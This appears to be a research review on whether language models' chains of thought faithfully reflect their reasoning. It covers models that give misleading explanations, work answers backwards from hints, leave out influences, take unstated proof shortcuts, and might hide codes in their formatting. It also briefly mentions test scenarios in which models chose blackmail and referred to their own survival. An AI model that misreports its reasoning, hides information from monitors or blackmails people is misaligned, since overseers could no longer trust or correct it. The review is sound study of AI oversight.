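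*What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen3 14B starts the second line with little planning and looks back to the first line's ending only near the end of the second. A good rhyme is therefore poor evidence that a model planned it.

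### Adding 36 and 59

The second case is a sum that Haiku can do in one forward pass. The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the total roughly, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates a total ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

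When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same features as before. The model's description is correct arithmetic, and it partly matches the hidden method, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But it leaves out the rough estimate the model uses to get the first digit.

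Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which mostly come from people who carry the 1. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the model's own method.

The model wrote this explanation after giving its answer, so the case is better evidence of how well models describe their past computation than of how chains of thought work. If the model had written out the schoolbook steps first, it might have used them.

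The same last-digit feature is active in text that contains no written arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### A step worked out backwards

The third case is the clearest example of a misleading chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that requires the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of the calculation, so the model was probably guessing, though the graph could be incomplete.

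In another version, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.755, and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, but the written steps present the 4 as the result of the calculation.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a chain that ended at the new one. On a problem the model could solve, which needed the square root of 0.64, it found the root of 64 correctly every time and always reached the right answer, whatever the user suggested.

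These two chains look equally sound, but only one describes how the model got its answer. The researchers call the example somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because that depends on attention.

Reasoning models are harder to study in this way because each graph explains one token, and their chains can run to thousands of tokens. Zhao and colleagues used such graphs to look for incorrect steps rather than misleading ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and combines the results into a small graph for each sentence. It uses these graphs to look for mismatches between the computation and the text.

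### Pushing an early answer the other way

Steering applies to many more problems than circuit tracing does, because it requires only one direction in the hidden states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used steering to test whether an answer a probe can read before the chain begins influences the final answer.

The experiment tested five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from a few premises. For each model and task, the steering direction was the difference between the average hidden state just before chains that ended in "yes" and the average just before those that ended in "no".

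This direction predicted the final answer almost perfectly for anachronisms and social judgments, with an AUROC of at least 0.988. It did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where written steps helped most.

The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its hidden states towards the opposite answer as it wrote. This often flipped the final answer, and for every model and task it did so more often than a random push of the same size. Strong random pushes also flipped about half of the answers, as would happen if they had reduced the model to guessing. Random pushes flipped fewer answers in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so these two give the clearest evidence that the direction of the push matters.

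GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, classified the written steps in the flipped cases. The table shows its labels for a random sample of 200.

| Label | Written premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning | All true | Yes | 5 |

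In a typical confabulation, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The judge was mistaken about the five chains it labelled sound, since all these answers were wrong. On a second pass, the judge gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

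More than half of the sampled chains had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Such chains became more common as the push got stronger, so many of them probably came from a damaged model rather than one defending an answer. The confabulations are harder to explain this way, because a model whose reasoning had broken down would be unlikely to produce the particular false fact that its new answer needed.

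Even these cases don't show that an early answer normally controls the chain. The researchers pushed at every token after the prompt, including those where the model stated its answer, so some flips may come from a direct effect on the last few words. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer. The direction may also represent a general idea such as "impossible" rather than an answer. Pushing a model towards "plausible" might make it get the facts wrong, and it might then reason from those errors in the ordinary way.

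Steering also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model in the study, where its effect was negligible compared with random pushes. It had little effect even on anachronisms, where a probe could still read the answer early with an AUROC above 0.9. Either the chain does more to determine the answer in that model, or this kind of steering is too crude to change it.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

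Researchers without access to hidden states can add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key left in the question's data. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

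Those figures appear in Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which repeats the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Young used 300 questions from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case if the answer changed to the hinted option.
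4. Judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

This left 10,276 cases from about 36,000 hinted runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each case. Young ran a second check that searched the chains for key phrases and had three other models vote on the chains that contained none.

| Developer | Model | Acknowledged the hint (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged the hint (second check) |
|---|---|---|---|
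| AI2 | OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| AI2 | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Baidu | ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| ByteDance | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% |
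| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% |

The acknowledgment rates are much higher than in 2025, but this is poor evidence that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The results also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B leaves about a third of hints unacknowledged according to one judge and about one in a hundred according to another.

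How often models acknowledge a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. According to Sonnet 4, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key and 77.7% of those that described the grading system. They acknowledged 53.9% of hints that gave a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those that claimed the model itself had chosen the hinted answer before. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

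A model may also mention a hint because the hint conflicts with its own reasoning. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. All of Young's hints pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer, so his rates may be higher than they would be for hints that agree with the model's reasoning.

Young's test can also err in the other direction. An unsure model may change its answer whenever the prompt changes, and may land on the hinted option by chance. With only one run per version of the prompt, the test counts this as the hint's influence and penalizes the chain of thought for not mentioning the hint.

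Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the answer they show the user. Using a simple keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, so many had little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, anyone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the hints mentioned in the chain.

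### Biases that nobody put in the prompt

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour on ordinary questions. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong on one of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly explained that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" 126 times out of 200, and in its reasoning it treated "south of" as meaningless for places so far apart.

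The researchers counted a pair of questions as showing an unstated bias only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. This was true of 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

A change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain part of the effect. But in a median of 18% of the biased pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument, so different recall can't explain those pairs.

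### Can an influence be too diffuse to report?

In all these tests, an unmentioned influence counts as a failure of the chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a hint may slightly change which facts the model recalls, how it phrases them and whether it goes back to check, often without being a step in the reasoning itself. They call this "nudged reasoning".

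Suppose a model makes ten choices while it writes, each between a point that favours option B and a point that favours another option, and answers B if at least six of the points it chose favour B. Without a hint, it chooses the point for B half the time and answers B in 38% of chains. If a hint raises the chance of choosing the point for B to 60% each time, the model answers B in 63% of chains. The hint changes many answers, but the model might have written any of the sentences without it, and there is no separate step in which the model decides to trust the hint.

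To test this idea, Macar and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They found 40 MMLU questions where a professor's wrong suggestion made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

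The model gave the suggested answer more often as more of the chain was copied, and the rise was usually gradual. The model didn't immediately reject the copied reasoning, as it might have if the hint had produced an obvious error.

However, the gradual rise doesn't show that the hint influenced every sentence. The researchers chose chains that ended at the suggested answer, and copying more of any such chain should make that answer more likely, whatever led the model to write it. A better comparison would use chains that reached the same answer without a hint. The model's choice of words is more direct evidence of the hint's influence. It wrote "Wait", which often introduces a recheck of an earlier step, 30% less often when it had a hint.

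The same study tested Qwen3-8B on job applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Chains of thought almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tests. But the name affected how often the model made certain points about the same CV. Some points, such as calling the candidate overqualified, strongly affected the decision. A reader would see a plausible reason for rejection and could detect the bias only by comparing many chains.

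Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make the related argument that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any explanation in words has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They generated 128 chains per question from three small models and estimated the probability that at least one chain in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability for Gemma 3 4B rose to almost 90% for groups of 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Larger groups made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's data or in a pattern of black squares.

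The 90% figure is compatible with a low rate of mention in individual chains. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention this hint, but at that rate someone who reads a single chain would usually not see it mentioned.

Both papers are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of a chain false. The written steps may have helped produce the answer even though something else influenced which steps the model wrote. Such a chain can still help explain how a model reasons, but it may not show why the model favoured one answer, because it can leave out the deciding influence. The argument also doesn't cover the cosine example, where the model divided 4 by 5, a definite step it could have written down.

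### Missing steps in maths solutions

Written proofs are a good place to look for these more definite omissions, because a proof should include every step its conclusion needs. Arcuschin and colleagues searched solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students, for what they call "unfaithful illogical shortcuts". In these, a model takes an obviously invalid step towards the right answer and presents it as sound.

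One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found that n = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, but its solution contains no such examination. The final answer, n = 1, is correct.

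The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, so they wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for shortcuts. A judge model picked out the steps that the written argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers then reviewed every solution it flagged. These results come from a later repeat of the test with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Developer | Model without extended reasoning | Reasoning model |
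|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 24 of 69 (34.8%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 26 of 114 (22.8%) |
| DeepSeek | V3: 22 of 79 (27.8%) | R1: 17 of 172 (9.9%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 72B: 22 of 51 (43.1%) | QwQ-32B: 19 of 115 (16.5%) |

The reasoning models took fewer shortcuts in all three pairs. The average difference was 18.7 percentage points with this judge and 17.1 with the original one. These models also solved many more problems, so they may take fewer shortcuts partly because they can more often find a real argument.

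A model might jump to the right answer because it has seen the problem before. The researchers tested this on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The judge flagged 17 solutions, and manual review confirmed 14 of them as shortcuts, so memorised answers can't explain all the shortcuts. When asked about the same steps in a separate conversation, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called them clearly illogical, so they could recognise the error at least when asked to look for it.

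Many of the shortcuts look like guesses presented as proofs, rather than poor arguments written to cover an answer the model had already worked out internally. In a follow-up test, the researchers took the problems where Claude had used a confirmed shortcut and generated 26 new solutions. Seventeen contained shortcuts, but only five of those 17 reached the right answer. The original test discarded wrong answers, so it found only the guesses that happened to be right.

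Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for solutions in which a model makes a mistake and silently corrects it later, as in the bakery solution, which has a wrong subtraction but the right number of bags. Such a correction would be strong evidence that the model was using a number it hadn't written.

Such corrections were rare in the five models the researchers tested, none of which used extended reasoning. Among correct solutions, they appeared in at most 0.12% for GSM8K problems and about 2% for MATH competition problems. The researchers think most of them occurred because the models had seen the problems in training.

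## Does the written text carry the reasoning or only accompany it?

Silent corrections are hard to study in ordinary solutions because the model has to make a mistake first. Researchers can instead insert a mistake, for example by changing the 56 in the bakery solution to 60, and see whether the answer follows the altered text. This requires no access to hidden states, so it works on any model whose chain of thought they can edit.

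Models need written steps for many hard calculations, and they seem to use the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a code in the phrasing. But they also write steps they don't need, and when editing the text doesn't change the answer, that result is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

The standard edits date from 2023, when *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, tried four of them on a 175-billion-parameter chat model across eight multiple-choice tests. The model's chains averaged only four sentences.

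| Edit | If the result changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The model still needed the later steps | It had already settled on the answer |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model uses what it has written | It may be ignoring the text |
| Reword the chain | The exact phrasing may carry information | The plain meaning is enough |
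| Replace the chain with rows of dots | Extra tokens help without any content | The benefit comes from the content |

The results of the first two edits varied widely between tests. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Ranking the tests by the effect of inserted mistakes gives nearly the same order.

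The low figures for easy tests were almost guaranteed. On the easiest science set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain, so its two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. A model can also depend on its chain without gaining much accuracy from it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the model relied on its chain more than on any test except AQuA, yet the chain raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

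Rewording the chain of thought left accuracy about the same on almost every test. Filler dots did not improve accuracy on any of them, though some recent models do benefit from filler tokens.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 175-billion-parameter one to change its answer after writing a chain. In a separate test on addition, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. The paper describes the larger models as less faithful, but the comparison measures only how much a model's answer depends on the written chain, and a post-hoc chain can still be faithful.

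### Asterisks in place of letters

Dots remove both the structure and the content of a solution. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) kept the structure and removed only the results. They gave GPT-4 words in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW.

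When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers by answering directly, it scored zero for most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line and then assembled the word, it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell back to about the level of answering directly when it was told to go through the same lines but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, or to think of the right letter without writing it down. The model had the same number of lines to compute on, so it must have needed the written letters.

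But GPT-4 didn't simply copy the letters into its answer. The table shows how often its written letters and its final word were right, out of 100 words per row.

| Words and shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
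| Nonsense words, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense words, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For 55 of the 70 correct answers on common words with a shift of 13, the chain contained at least one wrong letter. If the model writes S, T, A, Z, it may still answer STAY because that is a word. The same tendency causes errors on nonsense words. With a shift of 4, the model decoded 21 nonsense words correctly in its chain but answered with a different word for 14 of them.

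Repairs were more common with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised enough examples to have a second way of decoding the word. These silent repairs are far more frequent than the ones Arcuschin and colleagues found in maths solutions, probably because a word with one wrong letter is much easier to guess than a sum with one wrong digit. In this task, the model needed the letters it wrote but also used information it hadn't written.

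### Rewording 10,000 maths solutions

Lanham and colleagues' rewording test used short chains from a model without reasoning training. Reasoning models write much longer chains, and their training rewards the answer rather than the steps, so a model might learn to store information in its formatting. For example, it could use a bulleted list when a quantity is negative and a numbered list when it is positive, then use the list type later to recover the sign. People would see an ordinary solution and miss part of the reasoning.

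A test on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for such codes in maths. It had four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 chains of thought from the checkpoint that reached the right answer to a maths problem.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them, following rules that made the style more uniform.
3. Train the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet had reasoning training, to write chains like the reworded ones.
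4. Train another copy of the base model on the original chains, and compare the two on 1,500 MATH problems.

If the original wording had carried much of the reasoning, the copy trained on reworded chains should have done clearly worse, but the two scored almost the same. The researchers estimated that hidden codes could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy. They multiplied the observed gap by five in case the rewording had removed only a fifth of any code, so the gap itself was about 1.4 points, with a standard error of roughly one point on each score. Removing the chain entirely lowered accuracy by more than 50 points.

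The researchers also trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, so a long stretch of text wasn't enough without the maths. In a smaller model, deleting a random 20% of the words reduced accuracy sharply, but equally for original and reworded chains.

This is good evidence that the checkpoint's maths reasoning was mostly in the plain meaning of its chains, but weaker evidence about codes in general. Rewording may keep the order and layout of the steps, and a model trained on the results could learn any pattern that survived. A model could also convey something through the facts it chooses to mention, which rewording keeps. The test covered only maths, where the model had no obvious incentive to hide its reasoning.

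The researchers trained on reworded text because rewording a chain while the model is still writing it can cause other problems. In an early trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its MATH accuracy by 7%, even without any rewording.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reworded unfinished chains, using nine reasoning models with public weights. Accuracy fell and the chains became shorter. A hidden code would explain this, but so would a visible change: the rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which often come before a model rechecks its work. One original chain began with a "Hmm" and a remark that there might be a simpler way, while the reworded one went straight to defining the unknown number. In the published samples from the Claude test,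 by contrast, the reworded chains kept the rechecks, often in blunter words.

### Which steps matter to the answer?

The meaning of a chain of thought can matter overall even if many of its steps do nothing. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much each step affects the answer. It labels steps that affect the answer "true thinking" and steps that hardly affect it "decorative".

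Their method stops the chain right after a step and adds the words "The final result is". It then records how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. The researchers repeat this with slightly altered numbers in the step, and compare:

TTS(s) = ½ (|P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)|)

TTS stands for True-Thinking Score. y is the final answer, s is the step, s′ is the step with altered numbers, C is the text before s, and C′ is C with its numbers altered. The first difference tests whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is sound. The second tests whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is wrong.

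The second part accounts for steps that repeat or check earlier work. Suppose the bakery solution ends with a check that counts in bags: 14 − 5 = 9. With the earlier lines intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 9 only from 98% to 96%. With the earlier lines altered, the correct check might raise it from 10% to 60%. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, whereas the first kind of test alone would give 0.02 and make the check look useless.

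Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models and counted a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, Thinking Machines' replication on three other models, summarizes the original result as only about 2% of steps being truly causal. That is too strong, because it generalizes to all reasoning from one small model's result on one competition, using the highest of these thresholds.

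The score is also likely to miss steps that matter. It is measured by having the model answer immediately after a step, so it leaves out any effect the step has through later steps. After the line "7 × 8 = 56", a model that can't do the other two operations internally will give 9 a low probability whether the line contains 56 or 60. The step then scores near zero, although everything after it uses the 56. This could help explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most decorative steps were intermediate calculations. Zhao and colleagues accept that the method may miss some causal paths.

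They then deleted steps and gave the shortened chains back to the model. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the finished text contains many steps that the model no longer needs, though it may have needed them to write the rest. For example, if someone deletes "7 × 8 = 56" but keeps "56 − 20 = 36", the 56 is still in the text.

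Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 such shortened chains made the model's own chains shorter with no loss of accuracy on MATH. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but its figures show a drop from 732 tokens to 488, which is a reduction of one third.

### "Wait, let me check"

Reasoning models often stop to check an earlier step. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before such a check, left the check itself correct, and asked for the answer. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered, but at other times its answer was based on the altered numbers.

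In a summary of their work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that about 12% of self-checking steps in a Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. By this measure, some checks had essentially no effect, but roughly four in five or more had some.

The researchers also looked for a hidden state that controls whether the model uses a step. They derived a steering direction by contrasting high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then applied it to steps the model had been ignoring. If the steering worked, the model would now follow any error in such a step and get the answer wrong. On AIME, this happened in 55.5% of cases for the Qwen model, compared with 1.5% when they steered in a random direction with the same strength. For a Llama model on MATH, the rates were 14% and 5%.

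Pushing the other way, to make a model disregard a faulty step, gave less clear results. It corrected 91.2% of the Nemotron model's AIME answers, but random pushes corrected 76.5%. In another test, steering at the best layer made models follow correct checks in about 51% of the cases where they had ignored them. These results show that how much a model uses a written step can vary with its hidden state, and a reader can't see that difference in the text.

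### Putting a thought into the chain

An experimenter can also add an idea the model wouldn't have had. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. At the start of the chain of thought, the researchers inserted a resolution to leave that item out. Some resolutions gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans.

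The researchers collected 45,000 answers from three models. They then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and a judge model decided whether the answering model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Inserted reason | Item still in the list | Gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
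| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, the item appeared more than 99% of the time. The text of a chain can therefore have a very large effect on the answer. Hao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are not merely narration after the fact, but the test can't establish that for ordinary chains. The inserted thought was a direct instruction, which takes little reasoning to follow, and the questions had no correct answer. When the model writes its usual thoughts about great scientists, it might already have in effect chosen its list.

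The second result is that the models' later explanations left out the inserted reason and gave others, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used. The paper says the models conceal the inserted reason's influence, and reports that directions linked to deception were active during the explanations, but this correlation doesn't show that the models intended to hide anything.

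The disclosure rates for mild reasons may also be too low. The paper says in one place that the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it for all 30,000 answers with an inserted thought. If they asked it every time, R1 often had no omission to explain. Among lists without the item, R1's disclosure rate could be as high as 63% for mild reasons but would still be only about 7% for extreme ones.

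### When an edit changes nothing

In Lanham and colleagues' test, if a model gave the same answer after the researchers inserted a mistake into its written reasoning, it appeared not to be using that text. That inference is much weaker for current models, because they are good at detecting mistakes and may have corrected the inserted one. In one standard test of finding the first error in multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and OpenAI's later o3 model 91%.

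Von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and Wikipedia passages at five points in each chain of thought. They used 600 olympiad problems that all nine models could solve, along with science and logic questions, and generated 2.9 million continuations. The models nearly always recovered, though early edits did more harm and smaller models recovered less reliably. The recovery was often visible in the text, where the model questioned the odd passage and then returned to the problem. Noise or errors could make a chain more than three times as long.

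So an unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the text, that it silently corrected the error, as GPT-4 did with the cipher, or that it read the error and corrected it in writing. In the last case the text matters a great deal, and researchers can recognise this case by reading the continuation. They need evidence from hidden states to tell the first two apart. Every model could also solve these problems, and the question stayed in the context, so a model could always start again.

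A changed answer can also be misleading. Edited text is often unlike anything the model would write at that point, and the odd style alone may change the answer, regardless of the content. The 7% loss from dividing thoughts into blocks is an example.

Macar and colleagues avoid much of this problem by letting the model write the alternatives. They cut a chain off just before a sentence and have the model continue it many times, usually 100. They then group the continuations by whether the first sentence means the same as the original one, and compare the groups' final answers. Because all the continuations start from the same text and hidden states, and only chance decides which sentence comes next, a difference in the answers is an effect of that sentence.

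One study tested edits to a model's chain of thought in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone. The edits added sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising other options. Sentences written by people or taken from other chains barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, and even the same model's sentences worked poorly if they came from a different context. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. Simple editing tests may therefore understate how much a chain of thought affects the model's behavior.

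Resampling also shows how often a model returns to an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues define an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed before it stops coming back. In the blackmail scenarios, remarks about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision, though someone reading the chain might well have taken them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

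This last comparison is less well controlled than the basic method. To measure the effect of removing an idea completely, the researchers select continuations in which it never returns, and those may differ in other ways too. The method also can't test a mistake that the model would almost never make, and the main results concern decisions rather than maths.

### Is the reasoning latent?

Wang assumes by default that reasoning happens in hidden states, while Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force some of it into the text. The two positions are partly about different things, although they sound opposed.

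Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer can compute only so much in one pass, so a long enough calculation has to go through the text. Because models learn from human writing, by default they use that text in a way people can understand. The paper distinguishes this need to reason in text from a tendency to think out loud, which a model might lose without becoming less capable. It adds that the chain may omit relevant reasoning even on a hard task.

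Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions to separate the three explanations. One is a baseline, two change the text or the hidden states, two are matched controls for those changes, and the last only adds computation. In Wang's own similar tests, methods that act on hidden states did best on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, by 1.9 percentage points. Text-based methods did best on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, that made a written search plan part of the task. Extra computation did best on MATH, and no method clearly won on programming.

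Wang also compared damaging the text with damaging the hidden states that seemed to carry the reasoning. With damaged text and intact states, models did 4.9 points better on GSM8K than with intact text and damaged states, but 1.9 points worse on HotpotQA.

The MATH result is weaker evidence against written reasoning than its label suggests. The "computation" methods were searching over solutions and taking the most common of several answers, and both normally involve writing more steps. More generally, improving accuracy by changing hidden states doesn't show that the text was unnecessary, because a model processes its own text through those states. Wang presents hidden states as a default for ordinary tasks and accepts exceptions where a task forces the model to write out intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues' hard tasks fall under those exceptions.

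The editing tests support both positions within those limits. GPT-4 couldn't decode the cipher well without writing letters, and the early Claude checkpoint lost most of its maths accuracy without a chain. Extra tokens alone helped neither model, which counts against the view that only computation matters. But GPT-4's silent repairs show hidden computation overriding the text, and steering can change whether a model uses a step.

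Zhao and colleagues object that harder problems don't make reasoning more faithful, since models write many decorative steps even on AIME. But Korbak and colleagues' argument requires only some of the steps to be necessary, so this objection doesn't refute it. A chain could be mostly padding and still contain the few intermediate results the model needs to solve the problem. The padding does make the chain harder to monitor, because the necessary steps look like the rest.

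The claim that people can read the text depends on how models are trained, not on their architecture. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a definition of depth under which a model that reasons in short strings of invented symbols would count as no more opaque than one that reasons in English. Both models have to write down their intermediate results, but people could read only the English. The rewording test suggests that Claude's maths reasoning was readable, at least at that checkpoint.

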